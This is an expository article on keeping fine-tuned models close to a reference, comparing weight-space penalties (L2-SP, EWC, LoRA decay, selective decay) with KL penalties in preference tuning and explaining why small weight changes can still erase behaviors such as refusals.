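# Keeping fine-tuned models close to their starting weights, and why closeness in weights is not closeness in behavior

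## Two ways to measure how far fine-tuning moves a model

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already learned something general. In pretraining, an optimizer adjusts a large language model's billions of numerical weights (also called parameters) until the model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it on much smaller datasets. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to reproduce example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good outputs. People who download the finished model often fine-tune it again for their own purposes.

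Further training can damage what a model learned earlier. A model may get worse at arithmetic while it learns legal vocabulary, or stop refusing dangerous requests after brief further training. One remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the model's distance from a reference model, which is a fixed copy of the network. The reference may be the pretrained base model or a later checkpoint that has had safety training, but staying close to a base model that never learned to refuse does nothing to preserve refusals.

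The L2-SP penalty measures how far fine-tuning has moved a model's weights, while the KL penalties common in preference tuning measure how far it has moved the model's outputs. The two measures can differ by several orders of magnitude.

Some methods restrict the form of the weight change instead. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one, so the layer uses W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, this cuts the number of trainable values from 16.8 million to 131,072. The rank does not limit the size of the correction, because the entries of B and A can still grow during training. LoRA therefore does not guarantee that a model stays close to its reference in weights or in behavior.

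### Definitions

Write θ₀ for the full list of the reference model's weights, θ for the new model's, and d for the difference θ − θ₀. Weight distance is the ordinary Euclidean (L2) length of that difference:

weight distance = ‖d‖ = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

Researchers often divide the Euclidean distance between the fine-tuned and reference weights by ‖θ₀‖, the length of the reference weights, to get a relative change. For a single weight matrix, this distance is the Frobenius norm of the change.

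Function distance compares what the two models do. It needs a set of inputs, and for each input x it compares the reference model's distribution over outputs, p₀, with the new model's, p. The usual comparison is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

KL(p₀, p) = Σ p₀(y) ln [p₀(y) / p(y)], summed over possible outputs y

function distance = the average of KL(p₀, p) over the chosen inputs

KL divergence is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. It is zero only when the two distributions match, and it is not symmetric. "Forward" KL here means KL(reference, new), and "reverse" means KL(new, reference). Other comparisons also work. For example, in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) averaged the squared difference between two networks' output vectors.

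Weight distance is practical because anyone with both models' weights can compute it without running either model or deciding which inputs matter.

### What a small step costs

For small changes there is an exact link between the two distances. Fix an input and expand the log-probability of an output y around the reference weights:

ln p(y; θ₀ + d) ≈ ln p(y; θ₀) + dᵀg(y) + ½ dᵀH(y)d

Here g(y) is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the weights and H(y) is its matrix of second derivatives. Forward KL is the average of ln p(y; θ₀) − ln p(y; θ₀ + d) over outputs drawn from the reference model. The leading terms cancel. The average of g(y) is zero, because the probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum vanishes. Only the second-order term survives:

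KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd, where F = −E[H(y)] = E[g(y)g(y)ᵀ]

F is the Fisher information matrix, and averaging it over inputs gives the function distance for the whole input set. Reverse KL has the same second-order expansion, so the direction of the divergence matters only for larger changes.

In a model with two weights and F = diag(100, 0.01), a step of length 0.1 along the first weight gives a KL divergence of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 nats. A step of the same length along the second gives ½ × 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.00005 nats, which is 10,000 times smaller. If the formula held that far out, the second weight would have to move by 10 to change the outputs as much as moving the first by 0.1.

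Limiting weight distance does limit how much behavior can change. Within a radius r of the starting weights, the KL divergence cannot exceed ½λr², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of F, the divergence's curvature in the steepest direction. But holding the two-weight model to 0.00005 nats in every direction requires shrinking the radius to 0.001, even though the second weight could safely move a hundred times as far. A penalty on plain weight distance therefore either blocks harmless learning or permits steps that change behavior a lot.

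Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) accounts for each weight's own curvature by multiplying its squared change by its diagonal entry in F. A full Fisher matrix for a model with billions of weights is far too large to store, so EWC drops the off-diagonal entries, which record how changes to different weights reinforce or cancel each other. If F = [[1, 0.99], [0.99, 1]], the full quadratic form is 3.98 for the step (1, 1) and 0.02 for the step (1, −1), but the diagonal alone gives 2 for both.

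In real models the off-diagonal part can dominate. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, computed the full quadratic measure for publicly released weight updates and compared it with its value after randomizing the sign of every weight's change, which on average leaves only the diagonal part. For two SFT updates, the full value was 3.0 to 3.5 times the diagonal estimate. For four DPO updates on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it was between 489 and 9,844 times the estimate. Developers could correct a constant error by tuning the strength of the penalty, but this error varies more than a thousandfold with the kind of training. The result is a reason to expect EWC to penalize updates by the wrong amount, but it does not show that EWC fails, because Shiromani did not train anything with it.

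### Where the quadratic approximation stops holding

The quadratic formula is accurate only near θ₀, and some behavioral changes require moving well outside that region. Suppose a model refuses a certain prompt with probability 0.99, and increasing one weight by 1 raises the log-odds of refusal by 1. The Fisher entry for that weight on that prompt is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Reducing the probability of refusal to 1% takes a shift of 9.19 in the weight. The formula predicts a divergence of 0.42 nats for that shift, but the true divergence is 4.5 nats, more than ten times as much. Near-certain behavior has low local curvature because small changes in log-odds barely alter a probability of 0.99. A Fisher-based penalty can therefore be too small to prevent fine-tuning from removing a model's most consistent behaviors.

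How far the approximation holds depends on the update. Shiromani scaled released updates down to fractions of their size and checked whether the reverse KL divided by the squared distance moved stayed within roughly 0.7 to 1.4 times its small-step value. It stayed in that range up to full size for ten of twelve DPO and reinforcement-learning updates, and up to 30% of full size for the other two. For two SFT updates to Olmo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it did so only for the first 3% of the update on Wikipedia text and the first 10% on math text. Those SFT updates moved the weights more than 45 times as far as any of the other twelve, so it is expected that the approximation fails at a smaller fraction of the update.

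Far from the starting weights, divergence does not always rise with distance. Shiromani drew a straight line in weight space between two checkpoints of Pythia-160M, a small research model, from step 32,000 of pretraining to the end. The KL divergence from the starting checkpoint was 2.66 nats at 30% of the way and 0.40 nats at the final checkpoint. Training never produced the weights in between, and they perform worse than those at either end.

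### Large moves that change nothing

Conversely, a model's weights can move far without changing its outputs. Each unit in a hidden layer produces one value, and the next layer computes weighted sums of these values. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, therefore leaves every sum the same. A layer with thousands of units has an enormous number of orderings that all compute the same function, and most of them are far apart in weight space.

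Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, shuffled the 8,960 hidden feed-forward units in one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model. (A block is one of the repeated sections that make up a transformer, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part.) The shuffle changed the block's output by at most 0.0000095, which is rounding error, but it lowered the cosine similarity between the block's feed-forward weights and those in the instruction-tuned version of the model from about 1.000 to 0.002. Cosine similarity is 1 for weight vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, and two perpendicular vectors of equal length are about 1.4 times that length apart. Shuffling attention heads in three models lowered the cosine similarity from above 0.999 to between 0.07 and 0.15, also without changing what the models compute.

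Rescaling can also change a model's weights without changing its function. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. Dividing the outgoing weights by c restores the original function. For example, if a unit has no bias and one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, then c = 100 changes the weights to 100 and 0.01. The weight distance is about 99, while the function distance is zero on every input.

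After the rescaling, changing the outgoing weight by 0.01 affects the output as much as changing it by 1 did before. Steps of the same length can therefore have quite different effects on two copies of a model that behave identically, so a given radius does not correspond to a fixed amount of change in behavior.

Fine-tuning does not normally shuffle units, however. It starts at the reference model and moves by small gradient steps, and the cosine near 1.000 before Wang's shuffle is evidence that units keep their places. The symmetries prove that a large change in weights can leave behavior unchanged, but finding out whether training ever produces such a case requires looking at actual training paths.

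### Training paths in the two spaces

Benjamin and colleagues trained small convolutional image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labeled photographs, and recorded both distances during training. In one experiment, they started three networks from different random weights. The networks began far apart in weight space and drifted further apart, but in function space they began at nearly the same point, followed almost the same path early on, and separated only later. All three learned the 5,000-image training set perfectly and ended with about 50% test accuracy.

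A second experiment followed one network and compared weight distance with function distance at three scales: between single updates, between passes through the data (epochs), and from the starting point. Early in training, a given weight change produced a larger change in the function. The ratio of function change to weight change then fell and levelled off at about the time that test error stopped improving, although both the weights and the function kept changing. For most of the run, epochs with more weight movement tended to bring less change in the function. Measured from the starting point, the two distances had a clear positive relationship, though its slope changed during training.

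That last finding is the most relevant to penalties, which also measure distance from a fixed start, and it is fairly favorable to weight distance. Within one run, as the weights moved farther from the start, so did the function. But the ratio between the two distances changed during the run, so a limit on weight distance chosen at one stage would allow a different amount of functional change at another. These were also small classifiers trained from scratch, which is very different from fine-tuning a language model.

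Something similar happens in language-model pretraining. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) followed Pythia models through their training checkpoints and found that their behavior, measured by KL divergence, changed much less than their weights and stabilized early, while the weights kept drifting.

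### Function distance depends on the inputs

Function distance also has a weakness, because someone has to choose the inputs on which to measure it. Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, make this choice explicit by applying their penalty to the network's outputs at a set of "context points", or at points drawn from a distribution that the developer specifies. The penalty constrains the function only indirectly outside the region that those points cover.

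Averages can hide a severe change. Suppose fine-tuning lowers a model's refusal rate from 99% to 1% on one prompt in 10,000 and leaves every other prompt alone. If an output counts simply as a refusal or a compliance, forward KL on the affected prompt is

0.99 ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.5 nats

and the average over all prompts is about 0.00045 nats. (Counting the exact wording of each answer could only raise the figure.) Shifting a coin-flip decision from 50% to 51.5% on every prompt gives the same average. One of these models has lost a safeguard and the other has changed in a way that hardly anyone would notice, and the function distance is equal.

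Sampling adds a further problem because it can miss a rare change entirely. Benjamin and colleagues found that a few hundred examples were usually enough to estimate their function distance to within a few percent, which is encouraging for changes spread across many inputs. But a random sample of 500 prompts has only about a 5% chance of containing a prompt that turns up once in 10,000. In the refusal example, the measured distance would therefore be exactly zero about 95% of the time.

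Real updates are also uneven in this way, though less extremely. Shiromani measured released updates on a mixture of web, chat, math and code text, and found that 1% of the token positions accounted for between 11% and 44% of the total quadratic cost. The cost also depended on the kind of text. For an Olmo-3 model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on math, the update's quadratic cost was 4,356 times that of a random weight change of the same size on a page of worked math problems, and 235 times on Wikipedia text.

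A developer who knows which behavior to protect can do so by adding the relevant prompts to the comparison set. Benjamin and colleagues trained a network on eight image-recognition tasks in sequence, storing 1,024 earlier examples with the network's original outputs and penalizing drift from those outputs. The network kept more of its accuracy on the first task than it did with EWC or with plain retraining on the same stored examples. Synaptic Intelligence, another weight-based method, did better still. The researchers knew the old tasks in that test, but a developer can't add prompts for a rare trigger that no one has thought of.

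### How far released models have moved

Wang compared base and instruction-tuned versions of eight open models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Almost every weight tensor had changed, but the changes were small. Average cosine similarity within blocks stayed above 0.99 in all eight pairs. The average relative change ranged from 0.006 for Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 0.049 for Gemma-2-2B in six pairs, and was 0.110 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.156 for Llama-3.2-1B. The relative change is more informative, because a cosine similarity of 0.99 still allows a relative change of about 0.14.

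Updates this small are enough to turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions. Small updates can still be hard to compress. When Wang tried to compress the Qwen updates into LoRA-style low-rank factors with at most 5% error, the factors took more storage than the block itself in 87 of 88 blocks.

In Wang's data, larger relative weight changes went with larger gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.82 across the eight pairs. This is weak evidence, as Wang acknowledges, because there are only eight models, and they differ in size, architecture and training recipe. A knowledge test is also a poor measure of what instruction tuning is meant to achieve, since replacing most or all of an instruction-tuned model's blocks with base-model blocks often left scores on such tests nearly unchanged.

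Shiromani's measurements separate the training stages. The last column of the table shows what Shiromani calls leverage, which is the quadratic KL of an update divided by that of a random weight change of the same size at the same checkpoint.

| Training stage | Models | Relative weight change | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late stretches of pretraining | Olmo-3 | 0.37–0.38 | 0.78–0.95 |
| SFT | Olmo-3 | 0.15–0.16 | 5.4–5.7 |
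| Reinforcement learning from the base model | Olmo-3 | 0.0006–0.0015 | 388–1,508 |
| Reinforcement learning after DPO | Olmo-3, Tülu-3 | 0.0007–0.0011 | 410–665 |
| DPO | Olmo-3, Tülu-3, Zephyr | 0.0004–0.0014 | 378–22,570 |

Ratios in the thousands are possible because a random step is spread over a huge number of directions, nearly all of them flat. In a model with a million weights, one with curvature 100 and the rest with 0.01, a step along the steep weight changes the outputs about 9,900 times as much as an average random step of the same length. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning evidently move the weights along such steep directions. The long stretches of pretraining moved the weights by more than a third of their length but, per unit of movement, changed the outputs no more than random noise would have.

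Leverage is a rate, so a low figure does not mean a small total effect. The SFT stage of the Olmo-3 instruction-tuned model moved the weights about 180 times as far as the DPO stage after it, and it may well have changed the outputs more overall. Leverage also varies within a method. Shiromani ran DPO from the same checkpoint of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model with the developers' published recipe and with a plainer one. At the same weight distance, the published recipe had 4.7 to 6.4 times the leverage, so a cap on weight distance would have allowed quite different amounts of behavioral change under the two recipes. By leaving out one component at a time, Shiromani traced most of the gap to the form of the loss and the batch size.

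Weight distance is also a weak guide to where in a network the important changes lie. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), an audit of a model specialized for medicine, treats the size of each matrix's change as purely descriptive, because it locates large updates without establishing that they cause the model's performance. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar point directly in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*. They used a brain-mapping technique that arranges a model's internal representations along an axis according to how similar they are to one another. Neuroscientists call this axis a gradient, but it is unrelated to the gradients used in training. For six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the team measured how far each layer shifted along the axis between the base model and its instruction-tuned or reasoning-trained versions,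 and compared that shift with the relative change in the layer's weights. The median rank correlation across twelve comparisons was close to zero (−0.014).

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the shift in internal organization affects behavior by copying a span of layers from each reasoning-trained model into its instruction-tuned counterpart, with no further training. Spans chosen by the shift in organization raised average accuracy on three math benchmarks by 3.2 to 5.1 percentage points. In all 18 pairings of model and benchmark, these spans gave higher accuracy than equally wide spans centered on the largest weight change.

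## The L2-SP penalty in image classifiers

Most training recipes include weight decay, a penalty of (α/2)‖w‖² that pulls every weight toward zero. In a network that starts from random weights, this discourages overfitting. In fine-tuning it also pulls the network away from its pretrained weights, which hold whatever the developer hoped to reuse. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, therefore moved the target of the pull from zero to the pretrained weights w⁰:

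L2-SP penalty = (α/2)‖w − w⁰‖²

SP stands for "starting point". Some layers have no starting point worth returning to. A classifier pretrained on 1,000 kinds of object has 1,000 outputs, so a developer who wants it to recognize 120 dog breeds has to replace the last layer with a randomly initialized one. L2-SP applies ordinary decay to that new layer, with a separate strength β:

(α/2)‖w_old − w⁰‖² + (β/2)‖w_new‖²

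The penalty predates deep image classifiers. In 2004, Chelba and Acero, in *Adaptation of Maximum Entropy Capitalizer*, used it in a program that restores capital letters to lowercase text. They trained the program on 20 million words of the Wall Street Journal, then adapted it to broadcast news with well under 100,000 words. Their model had a weight for each of about 238,000 features, such as the current word or its last three letters. The penalty pulled each weight toward the value learned from the Journal, or toward zero if the feature appeared only in the broadcast data.

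Adaptation cut the error rate from 1.8% to 1.4% on ABC news and from 2.2% to 1.4% on CNN and NPR news. But the model adapted to CNN and NPR had a higher error rate on ABC than the unadapted model, 2.4% compared with 1.8%. Chelba and Acero had set the pull toward the starting weights to the strength that worked best on the new text, but the model still got worse on closely related text.

They derived the penalty from a Gaussian prior, a bell-shaped distribution that describes which weights are probable before the new data is taken into account. The training loss is the negative log-probability of the data. Adding the negative log of the prior and minimizing the sum gives the most probable weights given both the data and the prior. A Gaussian with mean w⁰ and variance σ² contributes (w − w⁰)²/2σ² for each weight. This is the L2-SP penalty with α = 1/σ², if the loss is a sum over examples. An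 α of 100 corresponds to expecting weights to end up about 0.1 from their old values. Ordinary weight decay is the same prior with its mean at zero. Both versions use a single variance for all the weights, which assumes that each is equally likely to need changing.

### How far each direction moves

Li and colleagues worked out where training ends up if the new task's loss J is roughly quadratic around its optimum w*:

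J(w) ≈ J(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the new loss. Add an L2-SP penalty of strength a, and the gradient is zero where

H(w − w*) + a(w − w⁰) = 0

Along an eigenvector of H with curvature c, this reduces to c(w − w*) + a(w − w⁰) = 0, so

w = [c/(c + a)] w* + [a/(c + a)] w⁰

Fine-tuning therefore moves the weights c/(c + a) of the way from their old values to the new task's optimum along each direction. With a = 0.1, they move 99% of the way along a direction with c = 10 and 1% of the way along one with c = 0.001.

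The curvature c in this formula is that of the new task's loss. L2-SP barely restrains movement along directions to which that loss is sensitive, and the formula does not measure how much the old behavior depends on them. If a skill worth keeping depends on a direction with c = 10, the penalty gives it almost no protection. Raising a to 90 would limit the movement there to 10%, but the weights would move even less along every flatter direction, and the network would learn little of the new task.

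L2-SP does prevent movement that barely improves the new task. Holding the network back by a full unit along the direction with c = 0.001 raises the new task's loss by about 0.0005, while the old behavior might depend heavily on that direction. Ordinary decay follows the same formula with zero in place of w⁰, so after enough training the weights along that flat direction end at 1% of w*, wherever they began. It thus erases pretrained values that the new task doesn't use. Li and colleagues call their assumptions highly simplifying, and real training often stops before it reaches equilibrium, but the formula does suggest that the two penalties should differ greatly in how much they make a network forget.

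### Elastic weight consolidation

EWC supplies the information that L2-SP lacks, namely how much the old task depends on each weight. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced it for networks that learn task A and then task B:

loss = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θ* is the set of weights after task A, and Fᵢ is the diagonal Fisher entry for weight i, estimated on task A. The derivation again uses Bayes' rule. The posterior over the weights given task A's data contains everything those data imply about the weights, so it can serve as the prior for task B. The exact posterior is intractable, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated it with a Gaussian centered on θ*, whose variance for each weight is the inverse of that weight's Fisher entry. They compare the penalty to springs that are stiffer for the weights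 that matter more to task A.

If the new task's Hessian is also diagonal, each weight moves a fraction c/(c + aF) of the way to the new optimum. With a = 0.1 and c = 10, a weight with F = 100 moves half of the way, and one with F = 0.01 moves almost all of the way.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, creating each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same random order. With plain training, the network lost its ability to do the first task as it learned the second. A uniform L2 penalty preserved much more of that ability but prevented the network from learning the second task properly, as one would expect from the quadratic formula. With EWC, the network did well on both. On sets of ten Atari games, the network never learned to play more than one game with plain training, but with EWC it could play several, though not as well as ten separate networks.

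They also checked the Fisher estimates by adding noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values lowered the score less than uniform noise did, so the estimates were informative. But noise confined to weights that supposedly had no effect lowered the score as much as the noise concentrated on low-Fisher weights. They concluded that EWC is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

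### What L2-SP achieved

For their main experiments, Li and colleagues used ResNet-101, a 101-layer convolutional network pretrained on either ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, or Places 365, a collection of scenes. They fine-tuned it on smaller datasets: indoor scenes (MIT Indoors 67), dog breeds (Stanford Dogs 120), and general objects (Caltech 256, with either 30 or 60 training images per class). They chose the penalty strengths by cross-validation and averaged accuracy over five runs.

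Forgetting was measured by putting the original last layer back on each fine-tuned network and testing it on the source task without retraining. The source dataset is Places 365 for the networks fine-tuned on MIT Indoors and ImageNet for the others. In the table, "Fisher" is L2-SP with EWC's weighting.

| Target dataset | Target accuracy (%), decay to zero | L2-SP | Fisher | Points lost on source, decay to zero | L2-SP | Fisher |
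|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoors 67 | 79.6 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 24.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Stanford Dogs 120 | 81.4 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Caltech 256, 30 per class | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 15.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Caltech 256, 60 per class | 85.3 | 86.4 | 86.0 | 16.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

L2-SP improved accuracy on every target dataset, and on Caltech it helped more when there were fewer training images. Its effect on forgetting was larger. The pretrained network scored 54.7% on Places 365, and after fine-tuning on MIT Indoors its score there was 30.6% with ordinary weight decay and 49.4% with L2-SP. In this experiment, the network that stayed closer to its starting weights also stayed closer to its original behavior on the source task.

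However, the forgetting results include no run without a penalty on the old layers, so ordinary weight decay may have caused part of the 24.1-point loss, and turning it off might have avoided some of that loss.

EWC's Fisher weighting reduced the loss of source-task accuracy by only another 0.4 to 0.6 points and did not improve target accuracy. Li and colleagues had expected it to help, and suggest that it didn't because target accuracy doesn't measure how well a model retains the source task. They also tuned the penalties for target accuracy, so their results don't show how much source accuracy Fisher weighting could preserve if tuned for retention.

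For the dog-breed networks, Li and colleagues also measured how well each hidden unit's original activations predicted its activations after fine-tuning. With L2-SP, the R² (the share of variance explained) was close to 1 in the first layers and fell to around 0.6 in the deepest ones. With ordinary weight decay, activations had already changed substantially in the first layers. Freezing early layers improved ordinary fine-tuning considerably, but no choice of layers to freeze beat L2-SP without freezing.

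Later work found that the gain in target accuracy depends on the dataset. Li and colleagues had seen a benefit even when the source and target were dissimilar. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) confirmed the gain on Caltech but found L2-SP worse than ordinary weight decay on datasets unlike ImageNet. *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* (Li, Chaudhari and colleagues at Amazon Web Services, 2020) also found that such penalties do not reliably help on dissimilar datasets, and that well-tuned ordinary weight decay can match them.

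The Amazon team's other results suggest that gentler training can have much the same effect. Momentum carries part of each update into the next, and lowering it from 0.9 to 0 cuts the effective learning rate tenfold. On Stanford Dogs, whose images come from ImageNet, this reduced the error from 17.2% to 11.0%, a bigger gain than L2-SP's 3.7 points on the same dataset, though the training setups differed. On aircraft photographs, which resemble ImageNet less, it raised the error from 17.6% to 20.6%. Staying near the pretrained weights helps when the new task's optimum is nearby, and L2-SP is one of several ways to do so. These findings concern accuracy on the new task, so they do not weaken the retention results.

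### Weight decay on LoRA factors

With LoRA, ordinary weight decay already pulls the model toward its starting weights. The original weights stay frozen, so decay acts only on the factors B and A. As they shrink toward zero, the layer's weights approach their starting values.

The pull differs from L2-SP on the full weights, because decay penalizes the factors and not their product. *GPart* (2026) gives the relevant inequality, in Frobenius norms:

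‖BA‖ ≤ ‖B‖‖A‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

Decay on the factors therefore controls only an upper bound on the weight distance, and that bound can be very loose. If B and A are single numbers, 100 and 0.01, their product is 1 but the bound is about 5,000. Training can move both factors to 1, which reduces the penalty and makes the bound exact without changing the product.

For larger matrices, the minimum of the right-hand side for a given product is the product's nuclear norm. This is the sum of its singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches inputs along its principal directions. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (2025) uses this to show that decay on the factors is equivalent to a nuclear-norm penalty on the update, subject to LoRA's limit on rank. The equivalence is exact for an L2 penalty on the factors but only approximate for AdamW, a widely used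 optimizer that applies decay separately from the gradient step. In practice the factors do seem to balance. *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers* (2021) found that in image classifiers with factorized layers, the factor penalty stayed close to the nuclear norm throughout training.

The squared L2 norm adds up the squares of the singular values, so the two penalties rank updates differently. An update with one singular value of 2 and an update with four singular values of 1 both have an L2 length of 2. Their nuclear norms are 2 and 4, so decay on the factors penalizes the second update twice as much. The L2 penalty shrinks all singular values by the same proportion, for example from 5 and 0.5 to 4.5 and 0.45. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) derives that a nuclear-norm penalty instead subtracts the same amount from each, which would take them to 4.5 and 0.

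Weight decay under LoRA therefore removes small components of an update and penalizes a few large ones comparatively lightly. Whether that protects old behavior depends on the directions of the large components.

The same decay setting is also nearly twice as strong when applied to both factors, because shrinking each by 1% per step shrinks their product by 1.99%. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) corrects this by multiplying each factor by the square root of the multiplier intended for the product.

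### Selective and layer-specific penalties

L2-SP applies one strength to the whole network at every step. Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, proposed applying the pull only to some layers, at some steps. Their method, selective projection decay, computes for each layer

s = −gᵀ(θ − θ₀)

where g is the gradient of the new task's loss and θ₀ is the layer's starting weights. If s is positive, moving further from the start would lower the loss, and the method leaves the layer alone. If s is negative, moving further would raise the loss, and the method pulls the layer back. At the default strength of 1, the pull cancels any increase in distance during that step. If an update would take a layer from a distance of 1.00 to 1.02, the method returns it to 1.00. Higher strengths can bring it closer to the start than it was before.

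The selection rule comes from treating the strength of L2-SP as a trainable quantity. The derivative of the loss with respect to that strength has the same sign as s, so gradient descent would increase the strength exactly when s is negative.

Tian and colleagues compared L2-SP with selective decay on CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions. They fine-tuned it to classify clip art and tested it on photographs, sketches, paintings and quick drawings of the same kinds of object. Without either penalty, the weights moved 0.59 from the start, and average accuracy on the other styles was 41.3%. L2-SP cut the distance to 0.34, with an accuracy of 41.1% on those styles. Selective decay reached the same distance with an accuracy of 45.3%. The two networks were equally far from the start but differed by about four points because their weights had moved in different places. At the strongest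 L2-SP setting, the distance fell to 0.03, and accuracy on clip art dropped from 79.9% to 27.3%.

The uniform penalty did help in one experiment. When the researchers fine-tuned another network to label each region of an image and tested it on corrupted images, L2-SP raised the average score from 44.0 to 56.7, and selective decay raised it to 60.1. All of these scores measure how well a new skill carries over to unfamiliar images, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a model keeps its old skills. Selective decay also uses only the new task's gradient to decide when to pull weights back toward their starting values. If moving away from those values keeps lowering the new task's loss, the method applies no pull, even if the movement damages earlier behavior.

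Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, chose the layers to protect by looking at the old knowledge instead. They used causal tracing, which corrupts a model's input, restores one layer's original activations, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. In Llama2-7B, an open language model from Meta, the layers with the largest effects were mostly the lower ones. L2-LoRA therefore adds a penalty on each layer's full update BA:

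η Σ sₗ‖BₗAₗ‖²

The weight sₗ is 1 in the bottom third of the network, falls along a cubic curve through the middle third, and is a small constant in the top third. Compared with plain LoRA, this weighting limited changes in the lower layers and allowed larger changes in the upper ones.

A separate test supports the choice of layers. Training only the two lowest layers on math lowered the score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, from 43.95% to 40.37% and did not improve the score on an arithmetic benchmark. Training only the two highest layers left the MMLU score at 43.85% and raised the arithmetic score from 3.29% to 13.42%.

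The evidence that the penalty itself preserves knowledge is weaker. After training on commonsense questions, the older Llama-7B scored 28.3% on MMLU with L2-LoRA and 23.1% with plain LoRA, against 29.8% before fine-tuning. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the original model scored less than five points above that. The plain LoRA figure comes from an earlier paper. In Zhang and colleagues' own sequence of three tasks, plain LoRA scored 25.7% after the same first task, which halves the advantage of L2-LoRA. After math training the scores were 23.8% with L2-LoRA and 23.1% without it, and after instruction training they were 23.6% and 23.3%. Zhang and colleagues did not report a comparison with a uniform penalty on BA, so the benefit after the first task may come from the penalty alone and not from the choice of layers.

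## KL penalties in preference tuning compared with weight penalties

L2-SP penalizes changes to a model's weights, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually penalizes changes to the model's outputs. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If a's reward is 1 higher than b's, people prefer a 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write high-reward answers, while a KL penalty pulls it toward a reference model. The reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026).

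### The objective and its solution

For a single prompt, let p₀(y) be the reference model's probability of giving answer y, and p(y) the new model's. RLHF maximizes

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/p₀(y)]

The second sum is the reverse KL divergence, KL(new, reference), and β sets its strength. Summing over every possible answer is impossible, so the training program samples an answer from the current model, scores it, and subtracts β times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for that answer.

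The best possible p has a simple form. Define

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln [p*(y)/p₀(y)] + β ln Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

J(p) = β ln Z − β KL(p, p*)

The first term does not depend on p, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when p = p*. The optimum is therefore p*, the reference model's distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

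Suppose the reference model gives some answer with probability 1%, and the reward model scores it 1 point higher than every alternative. At β = 1, the optimal probability is 0.01e/(0.01e + 0.99), or about 2.7%. At β = 0.2 it is 60%, and at β = 0.1 it is 99.6%. The answer's log-odds increase by the reward advantage divided by β, so a moderate change in β can determine whether an answer stays rare or becomes almost certain.

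If that answer is compliance with a harmful request that the reference model refuses 99% of the time, then at β = 0.1 the best model under this objective complies almost every time. The shift adds 4.56 nats of KL divergence, which multiplied by β gives a penalty of 0.46, but it raises the expected reward by 0.99. The KL penalty thus discourages a sharp change but does not forbid it. This is equally true if the prompt is rare, because rarity scales down the reward and the penalty by the same factor.

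*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes β as a Lagrange multiplier, meaning the penalty coefficient that corresponds to a hard limit on the divergence. Even a hard limit on the average divergence over all prompts would allow sharp changes on a few of them.

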